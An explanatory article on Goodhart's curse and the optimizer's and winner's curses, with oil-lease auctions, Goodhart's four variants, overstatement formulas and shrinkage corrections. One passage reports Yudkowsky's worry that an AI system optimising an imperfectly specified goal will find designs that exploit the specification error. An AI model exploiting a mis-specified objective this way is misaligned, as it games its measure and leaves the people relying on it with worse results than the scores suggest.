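# Goodhart's curse: why the top scorers on a noisy measure are overrated, and how to choose among them

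## What Goodhart's curse is and where the idea comes from

Goodhart's curse is the tendency of the top scorer on an imperfect measure to fall short of its score, because picking the highest score partly means picking the largest overestimate. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI safety, but the effect is much older and doesn't depend on computers. Suppose five people bid for an item that is worth exactly $10 to each of them, though none of them knows this. Each bids an honest estimate, and the bids are $7, $9, $10, $11 and $13. No bidder habitually guesses high or low, and the bids average $10, but the $13 bidder wins and overpays by $3. Somebody else may win a second auction, but that person will probably have guessed high too.

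The $10 is the item's true value, V, which the chooser cares about but cannot observe directly. Each bid is a score, U, the observed number used to rank the candidates. The score is often called a proxy in the literature. The error is the score minus the true value, U − V, so it is +$3 for the highest bid and −$3 for the lowest. Error that is random and unrelated to the true value is called noise. The winner is the candidate with the highest score, which may not be the best candidate. The overstatement is the winner's score minus its true value, averaged over many such choices.

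How far to trust a ranking depends on the reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between candidates. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and nearly every real measure falls between the two extremes. When the error is pure noise, reliability equals the variance of V divided by the variance of U. In the auction it is 0, since all five bids are for the same item and differ only by error. It is also 0 for a true/false exam of 100 questions on which every student guesses. The top tenth of the class will score well above 50, but if they guess on a second exam, their average will drop back to about 50. On an exam with no luck involved, reliability is 1 and the same students would repeat their scores.

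### From tall parents to oil leases

The drop on the second exam is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in the late nineteenth century after comparing the heights of parents and their children. Children of unusually tall parents were taller than average, but by only about two thirds as much as their parents, so a couple three inches above average would have children about two inches above it. The same thing happens whenever someone picks extreme cases and measures them again, and people readily explain it in other ways. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once met a flight instructor who believed that praise harmed cadets, because those he praised for a good manoeuvre usually flew the next one worse.

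In 1971, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, applied the idea to auctions. Oil companies were bidding for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. A tract holds the same amount of oil whoever wins it, but the companies' geologists gave wildly different estimates of that amount. The engineers argued that a company therefore tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued, so its estimates can be right on average across all tracts and still be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper, supported this hypothesis with a mathematical model and extended it well beyond oil.

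Thaler (1988) collected the evidence in *The Winner's Curse*. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. On 77 percent of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. The engineers had complained that the Gulf paid worse than "the local credit union", and a later study of 1,223 Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969 supports their complaint. It found that 62 percent of the leases were dry, another 16 percent lost money, and the average lease lost $192,128 in present value.

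It is less clear whether the companies fell into a trap. A second team of economists reanalysed the same sales using a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, and found that the leases made money overall. Even so, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less, and the median bidder should have cut its bids to 68 percent of what it offered. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, report that many economists were sceptical. Companies that complain in public about overbidding may be hoping that their rivals will bid less. Losses on the most crowded tracts could also come from firms that corrected properly for the number of rivals they expected but then faced more.

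Laboratory auctions remove most of these doubts, because the experimenter knows the true value. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (1983), by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson, reports on 48 auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying, but the average winning bid was $10.01. A few extremely high bids drove part of this result, and the students had no chance to learn between auctions, so Kagel and Levin ran longer series in which bidders saw the outcome of every round. Beginners lost an average of $2.57 per auction over the first nine, where theory predicted a profit of $1.90 for bidders who corrected fully, and 40 percent of them went bankrupt. Bidders with some experience made money in groups of three or four but lost it in groups of six or seven.

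The loss in larger groups is what we would expect from bidders who do not adjust their estimates. In Kagel and Levin's design, each bidder received a private estimate that was equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed distance of the true value. With four bidders, the one with the highest estimate should subtract 60 percent of that distance just to get an unbiased estimate. With seven, that bidder should subtract 75 percent. Many people bid higher when they see more rivals, although this correction should lower their bids. Managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better in such experiments than students.

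### From auctions to any choice by score

The same reasoning applies without rival bidders. A manager who asks for estimates of ten projects and funds the most promising one is both the auctioneer and the winning bidder. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) traces this observation to a 1974 paper by Brown, who did not name it, and to Harrison and March, who in 1984 called the resulting letdown "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler gave the effect the name that lasted, the optimizer's curse, and proved that choosing the highest of several unbiased estimates leads to disappointment on average. Selection alone causes this, even if no analyst is optimistic. In their simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest estimate is 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler suspected that such experiences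 help explain why executives distrust analysts' forecasts.

The idea reached LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, through the 2011 essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Yudkowsky later combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's curse. The term was in use by March 2018, when *New paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), linked to his write-up of it.

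Yudkowsky's term adds a claim about searching. Smith and Winkler's analyst has a list of options and an estimate for each, while Yudkowsky had in mind searches without a list. An engineer who keeps adjusting a design to raise its test score is selecting among all the designs within reach, even though she never compares them side by side. Anyone who searches for high scores this way is also unintentionally searching for places where the score exceeds the true value, and a wider or more powerful search will find more of them. The errors don't have to be random. If somebody wrote down the goal slightly wrong, the designs that exploit the mistake will tend to score highest. Yudkowsky's main worry was an AI system pursuing a goal that people had specified imperfectly. He also conceded that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

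### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The other half of the name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Most people know a looser version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A standard example is IBM's practice of paying programmers by the line of code. Longer programs may once have been a rough sign of more work done, but the number of lines became an even worse measure of productivity when the company began paying for them.

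In 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more formally. Height and skill at basketball can illustrate each one.

Regressional Goodhart is the case of the five bidders. The score equals the true value plus noise, so a very high score usually reflects both a high true value and a large upward error. For example, height helps in basketball, but the best current player may be only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects, since any inexact measure produces it. It may not belong under Goodhart's law, because selection doesn't change the relation between height and skill, and seven-footers remain better than average. The law in its usual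 sense fits the other three mechanisms better. Goodhart's curse still includes regressional Goodhart, because that is the part the optimizer's curse describes.

Extremal Goodhart is worse because the relation between score and true value, which held in the ordinary range where people observed it, breaks down at the extremes. Height usually helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, would have struggled to play at all. He was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder, wore leg braces, and had little feeling in his legs and feet. The relation can fail because the chooser's model was too simple, such as a straight line that fits well only near the middle of the data. It can also fail because the world itself changes past some point, or because the instrument does, like a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

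A plot of candidates shows how the extremal mechanism differs from the regressional one. The horizontal axis is the score and the vertical axis is the true value, both measured from their averages. If the two have a bell-shaped joint distribution and are positively correlated, the points form a tilted oval. Selecting harder on the score then keeps raising the expected true value, though by less than the score rises, and only the regressional effect is present. But if no candidate can exist outside a large circle around the centre, mild selection still finds candidates that are high on both, while extreme selection ends up at the far right edge of the circle, where the score is at its maximum and the true value is only average. So if results improve and then get worse as the cutoff rises, noise alone doesn't explain the pattern.

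Both of these mechanisms operate when the chooser only selects, but causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene. A person who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall, and take up basketball. Here height is the goal and skill is the proxy. Practice improves skill but doesn't make the person taller, because height contributes to skill and not the reverse. A coach who puts the whole team in high heels makes the same mistake with height as the proxy and skill as the goal. In a school, the crudest version is a teacher who changes the marks, which raises scores without teaching anyone anything. A problem is causal if it disappears when the chooser only picks among candidates as they are. A scout who looks for tall players therefore has no causal problem, though he may have others.

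Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party who has their own goals and knows or guesses what the measure is. For example, players who hope to reach the NBA might lie about their height. A team can prevent this by measuring every player itself, barefoot, but it will still overrate the tallest one. The mechanism is adversarial if the errors would shrink once the candidates no longer knew how the chooser was ranking them. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it. They also cite a story, possibly a legend, that when the British in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, some people started breeding them.

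### An inflated estimate and a bad choice

A winner chosen on a measure with some reliability is usually worse than its score but still better than the average of the field. Similarly, the children of Galton's tall parents were shorter than their parents but still taller than most people. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about their own noise model, in which candidates above a high cutoff are better on average than the rest. The winner is no better than anybody else only when reliability is 0, as in the $10 auction.

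A choice can be sound even when the estimate of its benefit is too high. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this distinction in a July 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, where he also recalled reaching the same result independently in a 2007 paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu. His example is a decision tree, which can be pictured as a clinic with several groups of patients and two possible treatments for each group. Giving each group the treatment that looks better is the right decision on the evidence available. But if the clinic adds up the estimated benefits of the treatments it chose and reports the total as what patients should expect, that total will be too high, because in some groups the treatment was chosen because an error made it look better than it was.

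The literature on auctions has the same ambiguity. Thaler distinguishes winners who lose money from winners who profit less than they expected, and allows the word "cursed" for both. Kagel and Levin complain that many theorists use "winner's curse" for the gap between the naive estimate and the corrected one, even when the bidders they discuss make the correction and aren't harmed.

Overestimating the top scorer does harm when something besides the ranking depends on the size of the score. In an auction, the winner pays the estimated value, and so overpays if the estimate is too high. If a funder has promised to support nothing worth less than 60 points, and the top applicant scores 65 but has a true value of 55, the funder should keep the money. That applicant may well be the best in the field, and the error matters only because the funder compares an inflated score with a fixed threshold.

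When some estimates are noisier than others, the ranking itself can be wrong. Yudkowsky imagines ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, but they are so hard to assess that the estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is unbiased. The highest estimate among the good actions will typically be around $12, and each of the five bad actions has a better than one-in-three chance of beating that by luck. Someone who chooses the action with the highest estimate will pick a bad one about nine times in ten.

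## Calculating how far the winner is overrated

The proof that winners are overrated takes only a few lines. Call the candidate with the highest true value the best candidate. No candidate has a higher score than the winner, so

U(winner) ≥ U(best).

No candidate has a higher true value than the best one, so

V(winner) ≤ V(best).

Subtracting the true values from the scores gives

U(winner) − V(winner) ≥ U(best) − V(best).

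In every choice, the winner's error is at least as large as the best candidate's error. Now suppose someone scores the same candidates many times. The best candidate stays the same, because the scores don't affect who is best. If its score is unbiased, its error averages zero, so the winner's error must average zero or more. The winner's average error is above zero if there is any chance that another candidate outscores the best one. Ben-Haim (2019) presents Smith and Winkler's theorem in this form in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

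The proof needs an unbiased score only for the best candidate, so the result would hold even if the analysts underrated everybody else. The errors don't have to follow a normal curve, and they can be correlated or larger for some candidates than for others.

The overstatement also has a simple relation to the cost of choosing wrongly. It splits into two gaps:

U(winner) − V(winner) = [U(winner) − V(best)] + [V(best) − V(winner)].

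The second bracket is what the chooser loses by not picking the best candidate, which decision theorists call regret. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses this identity to analyse A/B tests, in which companies randomly assign customers to different versions of a product and launch the version that does best. If all the versions are equally good, regret is zero whichever wins, but a sales forecast based on the winning score will still be too high.

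### Equally good candidates

The calculation is easiest when the candidates are equally good, because the winner's score is then the true value they share plus the largest of n errors. With two candidates and independent standard normal errors, we can work out the average of the larger error by hand. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The two errors average zero, and the distance between them is 1.13 on average, so the larger error averages half of that, or 0.56.

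For more candidates, the chance that all n errors fall below some level is the chance that one does, raised to the nth power. The average largest error can be calculated from this, though for most n it takes a computer. Smith and Winkler's 0.85 for three options is one such average, measured in standard deviations of the error. They also give 0.56 for two options and 1.54 for ten. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the averages for n up to 200.

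| Number of candidates | Expected maximum of n standard normals |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The value for 1,000 comes from an approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). For n candidates, the approximation is (0.942 + 0.2069 ln(ln n))⁴. It works for two to 100 million candidates. A better-known shortcut, √(2 ln n), is much too high when there are few candidates. For four, it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03.

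Multiplying the table's value by the standard deviation of the errors gives the average amount by which the winner is overrated. For Yudkowsky's five actions, each worth $10 and estimated with a standard deviation of $2, the highest estimate averages 10 + 2 × 1.16, or about $12.33.

As the number of candidates rises, the overstatement grows quickly at first and then slowly. Going from one candidate to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73. Even a million equally good candidates would bring it to 4.9. So a chooser who isn't sure whether there were 80 candidates or 120 can still make a decent estimate of the overstatement. But getting the size of the errors wrong by a factor of two makes the estimate wrong by the same factor.

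### Candidates that really differ

Smith and Winkler describe equal candidates as, in a sense, the worst case. If one candidate is far better than the rest, it will nearly always win, and that candidate's score is unbiased. To see how fast the overstatement falls, they simulated three options with evenly spaced true values and errors with a standard deviation of 1.

The figures Smith and Winkler printed in 2006 were wrong. Tim Nieman, a consultant, noticed the mistake, and Smith and Winkler attributed it to an error in their simulation and published new figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Readers of the original article may still find the old figures, which make the winner seem much less overrated than it is.

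| Gap between neighbouring true values | Overstatement, as first printed | Overstatement, corrected | Chance that the best option wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the true values are one standard deviation apart, for example, the overstatement is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, even though the scores pick the right option almost three times out of four.

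The old figures appear to measure how far the winner's score exceeds the true value of the best option, which leaves out regret. When the gap is 2.0, a wrong option wins 8 percent of the time. That option is nearly always the middle one, which is worse than the best by 2, so regret averages 0.16. This is the difference between the corrected 0.21 and the original 0.05.

### A formula for the usual case

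A chooser rarely knows the gaps between the true values, but may know roughly how widely the values vary. Suppose the true values follow a normal curve with mean m, and the errors are normal and independent, with the same spread for every candidate. The chooser can then calculate the overstatement in three steps.

1. The scores have a variance equal to the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. Reliability, the true values' share of that total, is also the slope of the line that best predicts true value from score, so a candidate with score U has an expected true value of m + reliability × (U − m).
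2. The chooser picks the winner by looking only at scores. Once we know a candidate's score, learning that it was the highest tells us nothing more about its true value, so the prediction in step 1 also holds for the winner. On average, the winner keeps a share of its lead over the mean equal to the reliability, and the rest is error.
3. The winner's average lead over the mean is the standard deviation of the scores times the expected maximum from the table.

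Putting these together,

overstatement = (1 − reliability) × standard deviation of scores × expected maximum of n standard normals.

If the candidates are all equally good, reliability is 0 and the formula gives the same results as the earlier table. Animal breeders have long used the other half of the calculation, multiplying the selected parents' lead by the heritability of a trait to predict how much the offspring will gain.

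In one example, 30 charities have true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100, measured in lives saved per million dollars. The blog post *The best cause will disappoint you* (titotal, February 2026) used this model, with errors that had a standard deviation of 50 for well-studied charities and 200 for speculative ones. If the errors have a standard deviation of 50, the scores have a variance of 100² + 50² = 12,500, a standard deviation of 111.8, and a reliability of 10,000/12,500, or 0.8. The winner's score averages 111.8 × 2.04, or about 228, and its true value averages 0.8 times that, or about 183.

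| | Error spread 50 | Error spread 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | 111.8 | 223.6 |
| Reliability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Winner's average score | 228.4 | 456.8 |
| Winner's average true value | 182.7 | 91.4 |
| Overstatement | 45.7 | 365.4 |
| Regret | 21.6 | 112.9 |

The regret in the last row is based on the best of the 30 charities having an average true value of 204.3. Quadrupling the errors doubles the winning score and halves the winner's true value. An impressive top score can therefore be a bad sign in a field that is hard to measure.

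The simulations match the formula. In ten thousand runs with an error spread of 50, titotal found a median overestimate of about 50 lives, or roughly 25 percent of the true value, and the top scorer was the best charity in a narrow majority of runs. In the formula, when the mean is zero, the overestimate as a share of the winner's true value is the square of the ratio of the error spread to the true spread. This gives (50/100)² = 0.25 for the well-studied charities and (200/100)² = 4 for the speculative ones.

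Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the formula on real candidates, which may not obey the assumptions built into simulations. They had language models write new versions of their own instructions, usually four at a time, and scored each version on 600 questions. They then chose a winner using a sample of 8 to 256 of those questions and used the rest to estimate how good it really was. Across nine settings, they compared the share of the winner's lead that survived with the share that the formula predicts. The two shares differed by 0.064 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With only 16 questions, the winner kept between 1 and 51 percent of its lead over the other versions, depending on the setting, so it is very important to know how reliable the particular measure is.

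### What makes the overstatement larger or smaller

In March 2026, titotal ran six further experiments, each changing some part of the speculative case with 30 charities and an error spread of 200. The formula explains most of the results. Slight differences are usually because titotal reports medians and the formula gives means.

Adding candidates increases the overstatement, but it also makes the winner better. With an error spread of 50, going from 30 charities to 200 raises the overstatement from 46 to 61 and the winner's true value from 183 to 246. Under these assumptions, adding candidates never makes the expected result worse, so it is better to consider more of them and discount the winner's score by a larger amount.

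Larger errors have no such compensation. In the simulations, the top charity saved 181 lives per million dollars when the error spread was 50 and 85 when it was 200. titotal used these figures to calculate what a donor with $100 million should pay for the more accurate estimates. Giving all of it to the charity that ranked first on the less accurate estimates would save 8,500 lives. With the more accurate estimates, the donor could save as many with $47 million, so the research would be worth up to $53 million. That figure depends on invented spreads, which a real donor wouldn't know, but it helps explain why re-examining the leading candidates can be worth a lot.

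#### Errors that candidates share

If the same mistake raises every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. Smith and Winkler use a small example with two equally good options, whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the winner is overrated by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average overstatement is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one of the two estimates is always too high and that option wins, so the winner is always overrated by the full fixed amount.

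Estimates often share some of their error. A wrong figure for malaria in Uganda would affect the estimates for both a bed-net charity and a vaccine charity, though perhaps by different amounts. Hu and Tang handle this by splitting each error into a part shared by all candidates and a part specific to each one, and calculating reliability from the individual part alone. Suppose the speculative charities' error spread of 200 combines a shared part with a spread of 173 and an individual part with a spread of 100. (Variances add, so the combined spread is still 200.) Reliability for ranking is then 0.5 instead of 0.2. The overstatement falls from 365 to about 144, and the winner's true value rises from 91 to about 144.

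titotal's simulations with shared errors show the same pattern, ending with a perfect ranking and no average overstatement when all the error is shared. This shouldn't reassure anyone about a particular decision. Every estimate in the list could still be off by hundreds of lives in the same direction, and these errors only average out over many separate rankings. The opposite happens when the charities' true values move together. The candidates are then more alike, reliability falls, and ranking them achieves less.

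#### Choosing several winners

Dividing the money among the top few candidates reduces the average overstatement, since the candidate in second place is usually less overrated than the one in first, but it reduces the average true value in the same proportion. In the speculative case, the top three of 30 have an average score of about 374 and an average true value of about 75, compared with 457 and 91 for the winner alone. The average score is five times the average true value either way.

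So when all the scores are equally noisy, a portfolio gives a less inflated forecast but a worse result than the top pick. titotal found one exception, when a single charity has errors ten times as large as the others' and the donor doesn't know which one it is. That charity will often come first by luck, so spreading the money over a few charities does better than backing the leader. When the error spread rose evenly from 1 to 200 across the 30 charities, the portfolio again did worse than the top pick. There may be other reasons to spread the money, such as a charity being unable to use any more of it.

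The simple formula fails for that evenly rising error spread because no single reliability applies to all the candidates. The median winner scored 321 and had a true value of 111. If all 30 charities had the same error spread of about 100, the formula would give the winner a score of 289 and a true value of 144. The average noise is nearly the same in both cases, but uneven noise leads to a worse choice because the candidates with the largest errors are more likely to reach the top.

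#### Pessimistic scorers

Some people respond that their estimates are conservative. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score reduces the winner's overstatement by exactly that amount, but doesn't change which candidate wins. In the speculative case, titotal had to lower every estimate by about 350 lives to cancel the winner's median overestimate. That correction would underrate about 95 percent of charities, and by more than the value of the best one.

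Even then, the deduction is right only for a field of 30. With five candidates, the formula gives an overstatement of 208, and the same pessimistic evaluator would underrate the winner by about 140. A fixed deduction also doesn't correct the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Shrinkage is the better correction because it takes more off the noisier scores.

#### True values with a heavy tail

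The normal curve may poorly describe how much candidates differ. In many fields, a few candidates are enormously better than the rest, so true values have a heavy tail, with far more extreme values than a normal curve would produce. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) models business experiments with this possibility in mind. In the model, much of the gain can come from rare, large successes that even a small test will detect.

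Heavy-tailed true values reduce the overstatement. When titotal replaced the normal curve with distributions that had increasingly long tails, the winner's score moved closer to its true value until the two nearly matched. The reason is the same as in Smith and Winkler's table, that errors of ordinary size can't change the order if the best candidate is far ahead of the second best. Making the distribution lopsided without lengthening its tail had little effect. Heavy-tailed errors increase the overstatement.

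In such a field, the formula therefore marks down the real outliers too much. It removes the same percentage from every lead, so the deduction in points grows without limit as the score rises. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, who work on experiments at Meta, proposed a correction that shrinks to zero for the most extreme scores in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026).

The formula's accuracy depends on whether the extreme values are at the top or the bottom. In Hu and Tang's data they were mostly at the bottom, because a rewrite occasionally ruined the instructions completely. A few disasters make the true values vary more, which raises the calculated reliability, but they don't make the top candidates easier to tell apart, so the formula overstated reliability. When Hu and Tang replaced the normal curve with the distribution they had observed, the average miss fell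 from 0.064 to 0.034. Someone choosing from a similar set of candidates should probably leave out the obvious failures before estimating how much the rest differ.

### One candidate and a bar to clear

A candidate can be overrated even if it has no rivals. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, points out that this happens whenever someone accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a threshold. He considers this the most general version of the problem, related to the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse.

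Suppose a shop tests one change to its website and keeps it if measured sales go up. The change really lowers sales by 1 percent, and the error in the test has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The measured effect is positive only if the error is greater than 1 point, which happens 16 percent of the time. These errors average 1.53 points, so when the shop keeps the change, it has measured an average gain of 0.53 percent even though the change lowers sales by 1 percent. In general, if the true effect is −e and the noise has a standard deviation of e, an accepted candidate looks better than it is by about 1.53e on average.

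The test is unbiased. In the other 84 percent of cases, the change looks, on average, 0.29 points worse than it is, and the two kinds of error cancel out. But the shop rejects the change in those cases and has no reason to look at the estimate again.

The overstatement for any bar is e times the height of the standard normal curve at a, divided by the area under the curve to the right of a, where a = (bar − true effect) / e. With the bar at zero, an accepted change is overrated by 0.80e if it is useless but by only 0.29e if its true effect is +e. A stricter bar lets fewer useless changes through but exaggerates each of them more. Raising the bar to 2e increases the overstatement for a useless change from 0.80e to 2.37e.

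Many selection processes combine both effects by taking the best of several candidates and accepting it only if it beats what is already in place. Hu and Tang's models kept a rewritten instruction only if it scored better than the current one. For 72 cases where a rewrite was kept in the first round, Hu and Tang compared the average overstatement with what their model predicted after allowing for the bar. The overstatement was 9.1 points against a predicted 9.0 with 16 test questions, 3.2 against 3.8 with 64, and 0.1 against 1.3 with 256. Some predictions for individual tasks were much less accurate. On one task with 16 questions, the overstatement was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, though each such comparison rests on only four to six cases.

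Statistical significance is a well-known bar in science. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that the average exaggeration of an effect's size grows with the noise and the height of the bar, and shrinks as the true effect grows. It also plots more than a million results from medical papers published between 1976 and 2019, and shows a striking shortage of results that failed to reach significance.

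By their formula, if the true effect is as large as one standard error, a study has about a 17 percent chance of reaching significance at the 5 percent level. When it does, the effect it reports is on average about two and a half times the true one. If a study had less than an even chance of reaching significance and reached it anyway, its 95 percent confidence interval contains the true effect less than 95 percent of the time. Small pilot studies are especially prone to these errors, and researchers often use their results to decide how many patients a larger trial needs. If the pilot exaggerated the effect, the larger trial will have too few patients to detect the real one.

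## Correcting the scores before choosing

Subtracting the average overstatement from the winner's score improves the forecast but doesn't change who wins. Smith and Winkler recommended correcting every score before comparing them, an approach they called "disciplined skepticism" in *The optimizer's curse*. Statisticians call it shrinkage. Each score moves toward the average that the chooser expected before seeing any scores, and noisier scores move further.

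### From repeated ratings to corrected scores

Estimating how noisy the scores are takes at least two independent scores per candidate. The candidate's true value is the same both times, so any difference between the scores must be error. Suppose a funder has six proposals and asks two reviewers to rate each one out of 100 without consulting each other.

| Proposal | First rating | Second rating | Average | Corrected score |
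|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 69 | 75 | 72.0 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 65 | 64.0 |
| C | 65 | 59 | 62 | 61.6 |
| D | 51 | 61 | 56 | 56.8 |
| E | 56 | 52 | 54 | 55.2 |
| F | 45 | 51 | 48 | 50.4 |

The funder can get from the ratings to the last column in four steps.

1. Estimate the noise. Half the squared difference between the two ratings, averaged over the proposals, estimates the error variance of one rating. Here the halved squares are 72, 50, 18, 50, 8 and 18, which average 36. Averaging two ratings halves the error variance, so the averages have an error variance of 18.
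2. Subtract the noise from the total. The six averages have a variance of 90, and part of that is noise. Taking away 18 leaves 72 for the true values, a standard deviation of about 8.5. Call this the true spread, and call the standard deviation of the errors, here about 4.2, the error spread.
3. Choose a prior average. The prior is what the funder believes about the true values before seeing the scores. Step 2 supplied its spread. Its average could be the average of the current scores, which is 60, or the average from earlier rounds.
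4. Shrink each score toward the prior average with Smith and Winkler's formula:

corrected score = weight × score + (1 − weight) × prior average,

where weight = 1 / (1 + (error spread / true spread)²).

The error spread here is half the true spread, so the weight is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Proposal A keeps 80 percent of its 15-point lead over the average, so its corrected score is 72.

The weight on the score is its reliability. If true values and errors both follow normal curves, the best estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the score, with each weighted in proportion to one divided by its variance. The funder's prior has a variance of 72 and the score has an error variance of 18, so the score counts four times as much as the prior. Shrinking the scores this way makes the same correction as the overstatement formula, so subtracting the overstatement as well would correct them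 twice.

Step 1 works only if the ratings are independent. If polished writing impresses both reviewers, their ratings will agree, and the funder will mistake a shared error for a real difference between proposals. The noise will then look too small, and the correction will be too weak. If one reviewer is consistently harsher than the other, the gap between their ratings will make the noise look too large and the correction too strong, even though it doesn't affect the ranking. The funder should therefore first subtract each reviewer's average from that reviewer's ratings.

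Six proposals are also too few to estimate the true spread reliably. The subtraction in step 2 can give a negative number, in which case Berman and colleagues set the true spread to zero. Every corrected score then equals the average, so the ratings give no reason to prefer any proposal. When each score is already an average of many measurements, such as patients' results in a trial or answers on a test, its standard error measures the noise, so a second rating is unnecessary.

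For the well-studied and speculative charities described earlier, titotal used a prior average of zero and weights of 0.8 and 0.2. An estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a well-studied charity and 50 for a speculative one, so a speculative charity has to score four times as high to get the same corrected estimate. The weight depends only on the ratio of the spread of true effects to the spread of measurement errors. If both spreads are twice as large for one type of charity as for another, the two types get the same weight.

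### Why the corrected winner isn't overrated

Statisticians call the corrected score a posterior mean, which is the average true value of all the candidates that could have produced the observed scores. If thousands of funding rounds produced the same table of scores, the same proposal would win each time, because the choice depends only on the table. Its true value would vary from round to round, but the average would be its corrected score, by definition. This holds for every possible table, so across all rounds the winner's true value matches its corrected score on average.

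An unbiased score is right on average if we hold the true value fixed and measure repeatedly. But a chooser knows the scores and not the true values, so Smith and Winkler argued that the chooser should hold the scores fixed instead. In titotal's simulations, where all the assumptions held, the corrected score of the top charity was too high exactly as often as it was too low.

However, shrinkage underrates truly exceptional candidates. A well-studied charity that truly saves 250 lives will score 250 on average, but its corrected score will average only 200. Shrinkage also makes really bad charities look better than they are. Gu, in *Empirical Bayes Methods*, describes this as accepting bias in individual estimates to improve the whole set.

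Correcting the scores can be worthwhile even for someone who doesn't believe in any prior. For scores whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the James–Stein method multiplies each score by 1 − (n − 2)/S, where n is the number of scores and S is the sum of their squares. With three or more scores, this reduces the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. If all the true values are zero, the average squared error drops from 1 to at most 2/n, or 0.2 for ten candidates. However, the improvement is guaranteed only for the total error, so the estimate of the winner may not be better.

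### When the ranking changes

If all the scores are equally noisy and all the candidates have the same prior, every score gets the same weight. The corrected scores bunch closer together but stay in the same order, as they do in the funder's table. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) shows that when scores are equally noisy and the errors are normal, the candidate with the highest score is the best bet, whatever the distribution of the true values.

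A higher score is evidence of a higher true value only under some assumptions about the errors. In one counterexample, the true value is either −1 or +1 and the error is either −10 or +10. A score of 9 can only be −1 + 10, and a score of −9 can only be 1 − 10, so the candidate with −9 is the better one. Real errors are rarely this strange.

Berman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about A/B tests in which each version gets the same number of customers. When the goal was to minimise regret, picking the version with the highest uncorrected score did best in all their simulations where the versions differed. Correction matters more when a company already has a good version and must decide whether the winner is enough of an improvement to justify switching, because it can change that decision even though the ranking stays the same. But some methods remove the bias by resampling the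 data, which makes the estimate more variable, so the company may fail to detect a better version.

When some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can reverse their order. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first is labelled 50 and contains exactly 50 coins. The label on each of the other nine is the number of coins inside plus one 20-sided die roll minus another. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Should you take the box marked 60?

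We can answer this with the funder's procedure. The difference between two such dice has a variance of 66.5, and the nine labels have a variance of 71.5. This leaves 5 for real differences between the boxes, so the weight is 0.07. The nine labels average 48.6, and the estimate for the box marked 60 shrinks to 49.4, slightly less than the certain 50. All nine boxes actually held 45 coins. The procedure still overestimated them, since nine labels can't determine the average exactly, but it led to the right choice, the certain 50.

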